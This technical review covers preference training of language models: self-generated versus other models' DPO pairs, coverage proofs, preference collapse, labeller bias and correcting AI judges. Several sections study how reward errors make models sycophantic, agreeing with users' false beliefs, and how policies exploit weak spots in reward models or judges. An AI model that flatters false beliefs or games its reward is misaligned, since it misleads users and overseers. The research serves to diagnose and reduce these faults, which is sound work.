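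With Gemma-2-9B-it, another finished chat model, Wang and colleagues got 68.4 from its own pairs, 65.8 from Qwen's and 57.2 from those of Athene-70B, another large chat model. A large model can evidently be a poor source. To measure how foreign a response is to the policy, they use a consistency weight:

w(x, y) = exp( average over tokens of log [ π(y_t) / Σ_v π(v)² ] )

Here π(y_t) is the probability that the policy gives to the token at position t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum in the denominator is the average probability of a token that the policy samples at that position, so a typical sample from the policy has a weight near 1. Gemma's own responses had an average weight of 0.91, and Qwen's had 0.54.

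The method that gives *InCo-DPO* its name combines the two sources in a single response by having Qwen write the first few tokens and the policy write the rest. With four tokens from Qwen, the average reward of Gemma's responses rose from 0.147 to 0.150, close to Qwen's 0.151, while the consistency weight barely changed. The win rate rose from 68.4 to 71.9. In one example, Gemma declined a request to describe a specific event, but described one in detail when the response began with "A few years ago".

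Asking Gemma to rewrite Qwen's complete answers in its own style worked less well. The rewritten answers scored as high on reward as Qwen's, but their consistency weight was only 0.68 and the win rate stayed at 68.4, so both quality and familiarity seem to matter. Wang and colleagues searched for the best prefix length and training settings for their own method but used settings recommended in earlier work for the self-generated baseline, so some of the 3.5-point gain may come from this difference in tuning.

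The quality of the chosen response matters far more than that of the rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave each UltraFeedback prompt five responses, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model on different combinations. When the worst response was always rejected, improving the chosen one from the second-worst tier to the best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best response was always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever of the others was rejected. With the chosen responses kept identical, widening the reward gap by lowering only the rejected responses' rewards added at most 1.4 points.

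This matters for self-generated pairs because a weak model's best sample may still be poor. Pan and colleagues also mixed self-generated rejected responses into their off-policy data. When the chosen responses were good, a 10 per cent share raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4. When they were poor, the win rate rose only from 25.8 to 27.7, still below what good chosen responses achieved without any mixing.

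### What cancels when one model writes both responses

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss with unlimited data. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_c and π_r, it is

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_c(y|x) / π_r(y|x))^(1/β)

The ratio π_c/π_r replaces exp(r) in the formula for the optimum. For self-generated pairs, let p(y) be the probability that the labeller prefers y to a random response from the SFT model. Then y appears among the chosen responses with probability 2 · π_ref(y|x) · p(y) and among the rejected ones with probability 2 · π_ref(y|x) · (1 − p(y)). The ratio is therefore p(y)/(1 − p(y)). The SFT model's probabilities cancel, leaving only the labeller's preferences. A bread answer that beats 80 per cent of the alternatives gets a ratio of 4, however often the SFT model writes it.

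The same cancellation happens when another model writes both responses. With unlimited data, the source would matter only because it determines which alternatives each response is compared with. The advantage of one source over another must therefore come largely from limited data, in which some responses appear often enough to learn from and others hardly appear at all.

When one model writes most of the chosen responses and another writes most of the rejected ones, their response distributions no longer cancel, so the ratio includes every difference between their styles. DPO will then train the policy to adopt the first model's habits, whether or not those habits affected the labeller's choices.

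Many pairs that developers call on-policy are of this mixed kind. In Tülu 3 (2024), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used the term for pairs in which one response came from the SFT model and the other from a different model. Adding them to purely off-policy pairs improved the average benchmark score, but this didn't test self-generated pairs, in which the SFT model writes both responses. Ai2 also tried five language models as judges, and the average score varied little, from 56.6 to 57.3. However, most of the benchmarks in that average test skills such as mathematics and following instructions, so judges that favor different styles could still lead to similar scores.

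Pan and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which an outside source supplies every chosen response and the current policy writes every rejected one. For small β, the DPO gradient is then approximately the gradient of

(β/2) · [ SFT loss on the chosen responses + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Apart from the KL penalty, training on such a pair is supervised fine-tuning on the outside source. In their experiments, DPO and fine-tuning had similar win rates, 37.6 and 35.8 on UltraFeedback and 19.0 and 18.7 on a smaller dataset. A developer who wants to avoid copying another model therefore gains little from such a pair, even though the developer's own model wrote one of the two responses.

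### Learning from two other models

Ai2's later work relied less on the policy's own text. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The method treats the larger model's response as better, so no judge compared the two. The trained model matched Tülu 3's average performance, although Tülu 3 had relied on GPT-4o's judgements.

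Geng and colleagues propose that a model can learn something from the difference between two responses that it would not learn from either alone. Pan and colleagues suggest that the quality of the chosen responses effectively limits how good the student can become, but their own formula shows how a student could exceed that limit. Suppose a smaller model gives dry air as the cause of stale bread 40 per cent of the time and a larger one does so 20 per cent of the time. The ratio of the larger model's probability to the smaller model's is 0.5 for that explanation and 1.33 for everything else. With β = 1, a student that starts out making the mistake 10 per cent of the time would fall to 4 per cent. Copying the larger model would instead have raised its rate towards 20 per cent.

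OLMo 3 (2025), a later family of open models from Ai2, applies the idea to a stronger student, with a wider contrast between the paired responses. For its reasoning models, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone didn't improve the student, but preference training on the pairs did. So a strong model can still benefit from pairs in which it wrote neither response, which fits poorly with a strict version of the two-stage account. The method doesn't help anyone who wants to avoid distillation, since both responses come from other models and the label depends on which model wrote them.

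### Why fresh samples help

A mathematical argument for sampling from the current policy concerns coverage, meaning how much the sampled responses reveal about the responses the best policy would write. Suppose the SFT model gives the starch explanation once in 100 answers. Only about 2 per cent of its pairs will contain it, and the labels on the other pairs provide no direct information about it. If a first round of training raises its frequency to one in five, 36 per cent of the next pairs will contain it. The second batch of labels is then more informative and makes the next update more accurate.

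Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a version of this for a simplified policy. Each response has a list of numerical features φ(x, y), and the policy has one adjustable weight for each feature:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y))

Let V(π) be the covariance of the features when π writes the responses. The coverage coefficient of a sampling policy π is the smallest C for which V(π_opt) ≤ C · V(π) in every direction. If C is 1,000, there is some combination of features that varies 1,000 times as much under the best policy as it does in the data. Kim and colleagues take the largest C over all policies whose weights lie within a distance R of the optimal ones. To bring the error in the weights down to ε, and leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of labelled pairs needed is

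fixed samples from the SFT model: at least C / ε²

fresh samples every round: about the larger of R² / ε² and C · ln(R/ε)

With C = 1,000, R = 3.5 and ε = 0.1, the first is 100,000 and the second about 3,600. Both kinds of learner need at least about C pairs to get started. After that, poor coverage increases the number of pairs the learner with fixed samples needs for each gain in precision, but it soon stops affecting the learner with fresh samples.

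The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the simplified policy can represent the optimum exactly, that every batch is large enough, and that each round of training exactly minimizes the loss. The lower bound for fixed samples is a worst case, because Kim and colleagues construct a starting policy that hardly ever generates the responses the learner needs. An ordinary SFT model may be a much better starting point.

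The proof compares fresh samples with old samples from the same model, so it does not show that a model learns more from its own text than from another model's. If another model wrote the fixed dataset, that model's coverage replaces the SFT model's in the bound and could well be better. Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that draws half its data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed in advance for good coverage. Under their assumptions, it needs only two rounds and no longer depends on C. Zephyr got its best result by training on other models' pairs first and its own second, which is loosely consistent with these findings.

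One experiment isolates the effect of generating new pairs during training. A 1.4-billion-parameter model learned to summarise posts, either from new pairs it generated in each of five rounds or from five passes over the pairs it generated in the first round. New pairs kept giving large gains, while the improvement from reused pairs levelled off early and partly reversed after the first pass. On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate rose from 32.0 to 45.4 after three rounds of on-policy DPO, compared with 41.3 after three epochs of the off-policy version.

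Two earlier studies compared the approaches under controlled conditions. Tajwar and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that sampling from the current policy helps most when the reference model rarely writes the responses that the reward favours, as the coverage argument predicts. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, also found an advantage for online training, but concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain it alone. Their offline policies became better at telling which of two responses people would prefer and worse at writing good ones. Kim and colleagues' proof does not account for this result, because in their setting a policy that has learned the preferences exactly is already optimal, whereas a real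 network can learn to rank responses it would never write.

### What the win rates measure

Most of the win rates above come from GPT-4 Turbo, so they measure agreement with one language model rather than with people. GPT-4 Turbo is at least a different judge from PairRM and ArmoRM, which labelled the training pairs, although GPT-4's ratings had already influenced PairRM. Length-controlled win rates don't adjust for tone, headings or confidence. Sun and colleagues chose them because they correlate well with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but that correlation is across many different models and may not hold between two versions of one model that differ only in their preference data.

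Absolute scores also differ between studies. Before any further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.6 in Wang and colleagues' evaluation, 24.6 in Sun and colleagues' and 32.0 in Kim and colleagues'. That spread is wider than most of the differences between models trained on self-generated pairs and those trained on other pairs, so only comparisons within a study mean much.

The advantage is much smaller on tests with fixed answers. In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, on-policy DPO led by 4 points on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 77.3 and the off-policy version 76.5. Both scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the off-policy version led by 57.2 to 55.5. When Pan and colleagues added 10 per cent of on-policy data to good off-policy pairs, the AlpacaEval win rate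 rose by 4.9 points and GSM8K by 1.4, while TruthfulQA fell by 1.9. Self-generated pairs mostly improved what the AI judge measures, so a developer who cares about the dry-air mistake would want to check the fixed-answer tests too.

Comparisons with human labels are much rarer. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a preference model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and various Llama and Mistral models. They then had human assessors label pairs of responses from their own target model. The preference model agreed with the assessors on 56 per cent of these pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. In later results, on brainstorming tasks where people preferred the longer response, the preference model chose correctly for 78 per cent of other models' pairs but only 59 per cent of the target model's own.

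In any experiment where one labeller judges both sources, its labels may be more accurate for one source than for the other. PairRM learned from other models' responses, so it may well be more accurate on UltraFeedback than on Zephyr's samples. If so, switching to Zephyr's samples also made the labels worse, and PairRM's mistakes may explain some of Zephyr's poor first round on its own pairs. Sun and colleagues used PairRM as a cheaper substitute for human judgement, so they had no human labels to help separate the effect of label quality from the effect of who wrote the responses.

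## How optimisation turns a reward error into behaviour

When a reward model overrates some kind of answer, training tends to make the policy give that kind of answer more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the formula for the optimal policy to derive a general rule for the size of this increase. The paper focuses mainly on sycophancy, which it defines as agreement with a user's false belief, but the rule covers any measurable trait of a response.

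### The covariance rule

Let g(x, y) be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g over the SFT model's responses is the trait's starting share. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β)/Z(x), so the new share is

E_opt[g] = E_ref[g · exp(r/β)] / Z(x), where Z(x) = E_ref[exp(r/β)]

Subtracting the starting share and putting both terms over Z(x) gives

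E_opt[g] − E_ref[g] = (E_ref[g · exp(r/β)] − E_ref[g] · E_ref[exp(r/β)]) / Z(x)

The bracket is the covariance of g and exp(r/β) across the SFT model's responses. Z(x) is always positive, so the trait becomes more common exactly when that covariance is positive. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the reciprocal of the KL coefficient, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimisation.)

The rule does not explain why the trait and the reward are correlated. Suppose the SFT model tends to use headings in the same answers in which it explains starch correctly. Optimising against a reward model that scores only the explanation will still make headings more common. So when a trait becomes more common, that does not prove the reward model favours it.

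For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the rule is easier to use in terms of odds. Let p be the starting share, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) over responses with the trait, and m₀ the same average over responses without it. Then

new odds = p/(1 − p) · m₁/m₀

Suppose 20 per cent of the SFT model's answers to the bread question blame dry air. The reward model scores these answers 1 point too high, but otherwise their scores have the same distribution as those of the other answers. With β = 1, m₁/m₀ is e, or about 2.72. The odds of an answer blaming dry air rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the share of such answers rises from 20 to about 40 per cent.

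| β | Share if overrated by 0.1 points | Share if overrated by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 99.98% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the bottom row is the closest to practice. At β = 0.1, an error of a tenth of a point is enough to double the share. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of a tenth of a point means that the labeller prefers the dry-air answer in 52.5 per cent of otherwise equal comparisons. An auditor would need about 1,500 such comparisons to distinguish that rate from 50 per cent. The table shows the policy at the optimum, but real training often stops earlier and may move the policy less.

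A reward error can also do harm without making the trait more common. Suppose the dry-air answers deserve 1 point less than the others because they are wrong, but the reward model overrates them by 1 point. The two cancel, so their share stays at 20 per cent, whereas an accurate reward would have cut it to 8 per cent. A developer who compared the model before and after training would see no change and might conclude that the reward model was fine.

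Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy that already answers confidently, whatever the user believes, is effectively safe from amplification, because the change in share is proportional to p(1 − p). This is right for weak optimisation but can fail badly for strong optimisation, because m₁/m₀ can be very large. At β = 0.1, a 1-point overrating multiplies a trait's odds by about 22,000, which raises it from 0.1 per cent of responses to 96 per cent.

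### Average scores and extreme scores

When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in share is approximately

p(1 − p) · (reward gap) / β

In the bread example with β = 1, this gives a rise of 16 points, while the exact rise is 20. Whether the trait rises or falls then depends only on the sign of the reward gap.

Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores dominate the averages m₁ and m₀, and a behaviour can become less common even though the reward gap favours it. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. In the bread example, the dry-air answers (20 per cent of the total) might all score 1, while 95 per cent of the other answers score 0 and the remaining 5 per cent, which are unusually clear, score 3. The reward gap then favours dry air by 0.85 points. With β = 1, the dry-air share rises to 26 per cent, but with β = 0.5 it falls to 8 per cent, because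 each unusually clear answer has a weight of about 400 and each dry-air answer only about 7.

By the same arithmetic, the mistake can spread if a few dry-air answers score very highly, even though dry-air answers score lower on average. The average reward gap therefore predicts the effect of light training fairly well, but it becomes a poor guide when training is heavy.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the rule. Let U(y) be the fraction of the SFT model's responses that score no higher than y. A response wins if the other N − 1 samples all score no higher, which has probability U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N samples can be the winner. Leaving ties aside, the change in the trait's share is

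N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

This is exact for any N, whereas the earlier rule describes an optimum that training only approaches.

Only the ranking matters here, so a lead of 0.01 points has the same effect as a lead of 10 if it always puts the same answer on top. In the extreme case, where the dry-air answers always outrank the rest, one of them wins whenever at least one appears among the N samples. The probability of this is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59 per cent for best-of-4 and 97 per cent for best-of-16. If scores within each group instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, a 1-point overrating makes a dry-air answer win about 56 per cent of the time at best-of-16.

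The usual recipe for self-generated pairs includes best-of-N selection, because it marks the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. If a fifth of the SFT model's answers contain the dry-air mistake and these always outrank the others, then sampling five responses per prompt, as Meng and colleagues did, puts the mistake in about 67 per cent of the chosen responses. A rejected response contains it only when all five samples do, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. DPO then trains on a dataset in which responses with the mistake are almost always the chosen ones.

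### What the SFT model never writes

If the SFT model gives a response zero probability, multiplying by exp(r/β) leaves it at zero, however high the reward. Best-of-N also can't select a response the model never samples. In this idealised setting, self-generated data can amplify what the model already does sometimes, but can't add anything new.

This limits both the harm and the good a labeller can do. Its preference for an odd phrase has no effect on a model that never uses the phrase. Similarly, a labeller that can recognise the correct explanation of why bread goes stale can't teach it to a model that never mentions starch.

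Language models hardly ever give a piece of text a probability of exactly zero, so whether optimisation can make a trait common depends in practice on how rare it is to begin with. A one-in-a-million trait needs a reward lead of 13.8 points to reach half of all responses with β = 1, but only 1.4 points with β = 0.1. Finite data imposes a stricter limit. Five samples for each of 64,000 prompts make 320,000 responses, and a one-in-a-million trait most likely won't appear in any of them, in which case training on pairs of these responses can't reward it.

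Common habits can still combine into a style that looks new. Suppose five habits each appear independently in 10 per cent of the SFT model's responses, so that all five appear together in 1 response in 100,000. If training raises each to 50 per cent and they remain independent, they appear together in 1 response in 32. A user might reasonably call that a new style, although the SFT model already had each habit.

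### Where real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the exact optimum. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same two assumptions, which they call working hypotheses, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose a reward model overrates a confident tone in answers about cooking but scores tone correctly in answers about medicine. Training on the cooking prompts may well make the medical answers more confident too. A trait can therefore increase on prompts where it has no covariance with the reward, or where the SFT model never showed it, so "nothing new" applies only to each prompt considered separately.

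Off-policy DPO trains a model on responses it did not generate, such as those from other models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's implicit reward is undefined where the reference model gives zero probability and poorly calibrated where the probability is small. The reference model often gives other models' responses a small probability. Pan and colleagues showed that DPO on such responses can also come close to ordinary fine-tuning, and so it can teach a model text it would not have written.

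Even with self-generated pairs, DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, provided it lowers the rejected one more. The lost probability then goes to text that appears in neither response and that no labeller has judged.

Shapira and colleagues also assume a reward model trained on unlimited data. They acknowledge that reward models trained on finite data, and policies that exploit their weak spots, could change the predicted effect. The rule is best read as a baseline for how a known error affects a policy that can move freely, without any of these complications.

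### Measuring the gap for sycophancy

To measure how often a reward model favours agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues used questions from SycophancyEval, a set of prompts built on factual benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

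The model generated 128 responses to each prompt, 64 with a system prompt to support the user's stance and 64 with one to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons without AI feedback, then scored the responses. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the responses meant to support the user had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

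So on most prompts the reward models favoured the correction. But a count of positive gaps is not enough to tell whether sycophancy rises overall. That depends on the average change across prompts, which reflects the size of each gap and how often the SFT model already agrees with the user.

The larger weakness is that the answers were written under instructions, while the covariance rule concerns the responses that the starting policy would give without them. A model told to agree, and never to admit that the user might be wrong, probably agrees more emphatically than it otherwise would. Shapira and colleagues warn that the reward models may be responding to an encouraging or assertive style, and they did not control for length or sentiment.

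Sampling noise also affects the count. With 64 responses in each group, the standard error of a gap is about 0.18 of the standard deviation of the scores, so a prompt with a true gap near zero could show a positive or negative gap by chance. Not every positive gap is an error, either. In one prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which involves no false belief to correct.

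A second experiment partly addresses the objection about instructed answers. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by the sign of the measured gap, then ran best-of-N on a different model, an 8-billion-parameter SFT model with no instruction to agree or disagree. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. The gap between instructed answers therefore predicted at least the direction in which selection would change another model's ordinary answers. The same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. That is appropriate for testing the rule, which the results support, but it does not show that the reward model's scores match what people want.

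After PPO, that SFT model was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This fits the account, but the comparison covers a single pair of existing models, and a reward gap is only one of several possible causes of the increase.

### A penalty that stops the growth

If agreement grows because its average weight m₁ exceeds m₀, subtracting the right amount from the reward of agreeing responses will stop it. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient penalty is

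λ(x) = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

Training subtracts a penalty, λ(x), from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. This produces the policy that, among all those no more sycophantic than the SFT model, is closest in KL divergence to the one that training without the penalty would have produced. If the user in the example suggested that dry air was to blame, and β = 1, then m₁/m₀ = e and λ = 1. The penalty cancels the 1-point overrating, so the share of responses that blame dry air returns to 20 per cent.

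The penalty restores the SFT model's rate of agreement, which may not be the right rate. In the case where a 1-point overrating cancels a 1-point fault, m₁ equals m₀ and the penalty is zero. The policy still gives dry air as the cause in 20 per cent of its answers, although an accurate reward would have reduced that to 8 per cent.

To use the penalty, the developer also has to recognise which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it, even when the endorsement is as subtle as a selective choice of facts. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge, a small classifier or a probe on the model's internal activations. Each of these will make mistakes, and the policy may learn to exploit them just as it exploits mistakes in the reward model. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would also take too much compute at scale, so they propose using a single value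 for all prompts that contain a false belief.

Nobody has tested the minimal penalty in training, as far as the paper reports. The nearest evidence is from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and, by Shapira and colleagues' account, reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. That result supports penalising agreement in general. The minimal penalty is meant to sacrifice less of what preference training is good for, but Shapira and colleagues leave measuring that benefit to future work.

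### Preference collapse: a correct reward and the wrong spread

Xiao and colleagues show that even when a reward model represents human preferences perfectly, the policy trained with it can end up with a different spread of preferences.

Take a request to suggest a drink, where 60 per cent of people prefer the answer "coffee" to the answer "tea". The odds in favour of coffee are 1.5, and a correct reward model gives it a lead of log 1.5, or about 0.41 points. For two responses, the formula for the optimal policy becomes

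policy's odds = SFT model's odds × (people's odds)^(1/β)

The policy matches the people's preferences only if β is 1 and the SFT model is equally likely to give either answer. If β is 1 but the SFT model suggests coffee 20 per cent of the time, the policy suggests it 27 per cent of the time. If the SFT model starts at 90 per cent, the policy ends at 93 per cent. With β = 0.1, even the model that started at 20 per cent ends at 94 per cent.

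In the extreme, the minority answer disappears, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the majority answer, even if people prefer it by only 51 to 49. With the penalty, the optimal policy never gives an answer that the SFT model never gives, however many people prefer it. Slocum and colleagues calculate that if people prefer one answer by 80 to 20 and the SFT model gives both equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the majority answer 99.9999 per cent of the time.

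When people fall into groups with different tastes, the reward model can be wrong before the policy is optimised. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) considers populations of two groups, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. It proves that for any RLHF algorithm there is such a population for which the learned reward is arbitrarily far from the population's average reward.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Xiao and colleagues blame the reference model, whose imbalances pass into the policy through the KL penalty. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty itself, because a single coefficient controls both of its parts. The KL divergence equals a cross-entropy (how unlikely the policy's text is under the reference model) minus an entropy (how varied the policy's text is). *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the cause as the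 goal of maximising expected reward. The formula is consistent with all three explanations. A small β exaggerates the majority's preference, and a large β keeps the policy close to the SFT model, so no single value of β will in general produce the human proportions.

Slocum and colleagues therefore give the entropy its own coefficient, α, which changes the formula to

policy's odds = (SFT model's odds)^(β/α) × (people's odds)^(1/α)

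With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the model that started at 20 per cent coffee ends at 57 per cent, close to the 60 per cent of people who prefer coffee. Xiao and colleagues also tried replacing the KL penalty with an entropy term alone. In theory, this makes the policy match the reward model's preferences exactly, but in practice it made a 1.3-billion-parameter model produce unreadable text. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible answers, and a reward model that was not trained on such strings may not score them low enough to keep their total probability down.

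The working version of the method applies the entropy term only to text to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. A mismatch score compares the policy's relative probabilities for two sampled responses to a prompt with the reward model's preference between them, and zero is a perfect match. For Llama-2-7B with β = 1, this version reduced the score from 2.23 to 1.57. Average response length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, and the entropy of the output fell, even though the method is meant to preserve variety.

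Comparing the probabilities of two responses is a doubtful way to measure a model's preferences. A long response has a far lower probability than a short one because it contains more tokens, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may explain why the reference model's preferences came out so lopsided. A policy can also recommend coffee in thousands of wordings, so the probabilities of two particular texts are weak evidence of how often it recommends coffee in total, which is what matters to anyone worried about minority views.

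Counting features of the text avoids this problem. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, and it frequently reused the same name, gender and family relationship. Probably nobody has a strong preference about the doctor's name, so a slight bias in the labels or in the SFT model's outputs could have been enough to cause the repetition. Their method restored much of the variety and harmed the prose less than raising the sampling temperature did.

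A model can lose diversity before preference training begins. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which some families of models lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. It also cites evidence that annotators favour responses that a base model finds more likely, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that accurately captures annotators' preferences will learn this one too. If this preference adds c · log π_ref to the score, the optimal policy raises the SFT model's probabilities to the power 1 + c/β. With c and β both at 0.1, it squares them, and after normalisation an answer that the SFT model gave 80 per cent of the time rises to 94 per cent.

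A narrow policy is therefore weak evidence of a biased reward model, because an accurate one can also narrow the policy. Narrowing is not always a fault, either. Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match human proportions only on questions without a single correct answer. The bread question has a correct answer, so the policy's answers should not reflect the share of people who believe the dry-air explanation. Some disagreement between annotators is also noise, and exaggerating the majority's choice can then work like taking a vote. Raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the Anthropic comparisons that Slocum and colleagues trained on, and the best results came from a setting between the standard objective and full proportionality.

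## How errors enter the reward model, and how the policy's own outputs cause some of them

A reward model might overrate the dry-air explanation of stale bread for several reasons. The people or AI judges who labelled its training pairs may believe the explanation. The pairs may have come from a model that rarely mentioned dry air, so the reward model never learned to mark it down. Or labellers may have chosen the answers that blame dry air because they were the clearest. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others, so it matters which one caused the error.

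### Labellers with a consistent taste

Random labelling mistakes weaken the reward signal but don't reverse it. Suppose people prefer the starch answer to the dry-air answer 80 per cent of the time, and a labeller randomly flips one label in five. The starch answer then wins 68 per cent of the recorded comparisons, and its lead in reward falls from 1.39 to 0.75. As long as the chance of a flip is the same for every pair and below one half, the preferred answer still earns the higher reward.

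A labeller's consistent taste can reverse the reward model's ranking of two answers. If other people would choose a confident-sounding answer 48 per cent of the time, a labeller who is 5 percentage points more likely to choose it will do so 53 per cent of the time, and the reward model will learn to rank it above the answer most people prefer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, show how to undo random flips without any clean labels. If η is the share of flipped labels and a = η/(1 − η), they replace the usual reward-model loss with

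L = −log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)]

where Δ is the chosen response's lead in score. The usual loss pushes hardest on pairs that the reward model confidently ranks the wrong way round. The new loss almost ignores those pairs, on the assumption that the label is the mistake. This works only if every pair is equally likely to have a flipped label. When labellers share a taste, the reward model may learn the taste first, and the labels that contradict it will then look like the mistakes.

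Shared tastes might come from working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that tired or distressed raters judge differently from rested ones. If a fraction f of the labels come from tired or distressed raters, and their state shifts the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the recorded preference shifts by f · δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even preference becomes 53 per cent, and the favoured answer's reward is higher by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Under the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the answer's odds by about 3.3.

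Collecting more labels can measure the shifted preference more precisely, but it does not reduce f · δ. It may not even add much precision, because raters who share an employer and a schedule may make similar judgements. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and their labels carry as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal the shift, since they all lean the same way.

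Nobody has yet shown that psychological strain changes raters' preference labels, and the documented strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation, especially on prompts about distress or loneliness. A company with timestamped labels could test whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, controlling for changes in topic, model version and instructions. The values of f and δ above are illustrative, but the arithmetic holds for any shared taste, whatever its origin.

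### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

AI judges have known biases, such as favouring whichever answer is shown first. Human labels are more trustworthy but expensive, so a developer may have many AI labels and only a few human ones. Mixing the two leaves most of the judge's bias in place. Xia, Xia and colleagues instead use the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it (*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, 2026).

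Their main method, debiased DPO, needs both a human label and an AI label for each pair in the small set. Let ℓ be the ordinary DPO loss on one pair. The corrected loss is

L = average of ℓ(AI label) over the AI-labelled pairs − average of w · [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)] over the human-labelled pairs

The first average is the loss that training would use if the developer trusted the judge. The second estimates how far the judge's labels distort it. The two terms based on the judge's labels cancel in expectation, leaving the loss that a full set of human labels would have given.

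The correction is simple in DPO. Let u be the implicit reward of the first response minus that of the second. The loss is −log σ(u) when the first response is chosen and −log σ(−u) when the second is, and these differ by exactly u. So a pair contributes nothing to the correction when the person and the judge agree, and pushes u towards the person's choice when they disagree. If the judge picks the more confident answer in 70 per cent of pairs and people pick it in 50 per cent, the human-labelled sample shows the 20-point excess and the correction removes it from the whole dataset.

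The weight w is needed when different models wrote the two sets of pairs. It is the probability that the model that wrote the AI-labelled set would produce a given pair of responses, divided by the probability that the model that wrote the human-labelled set would produce the same pair. If the SFT model wrote both sets, w is 1 for every pair and doesn't need to be estimated. This is a practical reason to have people label a sample of the policy's own pairs instead of using a public dataset.

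Xia and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the reward lost by the resulting policy is at most of the order of

(1/β) · [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · (error in w)]

Here N is the number of AI-labelled pairs, n is the number of human-labelled pairs, v measures the complexity of the policy class and ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. The bound also has a constant that grows when some responses are very rare. If the judge and people disagree on 10 per cent of pairs, using the judge shrinks the middle term as much as collecting ten times as many human labels would. A good judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed, but not to zero.

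The proof assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that some policy in the class fits them exactly. It also assumes that the two writers give reasonable probability to the same responses, because no weight can recover information about answers that people never saw. Finally, it assumes that the policy class is not too flexible, which is doubtful for a large network. The correction pushes u with constant strength however far u has already moved, so a network that memorises individual pairs could keep lowering the loss by driving u towards infinity on the few pairs where the judge and the person disagree.

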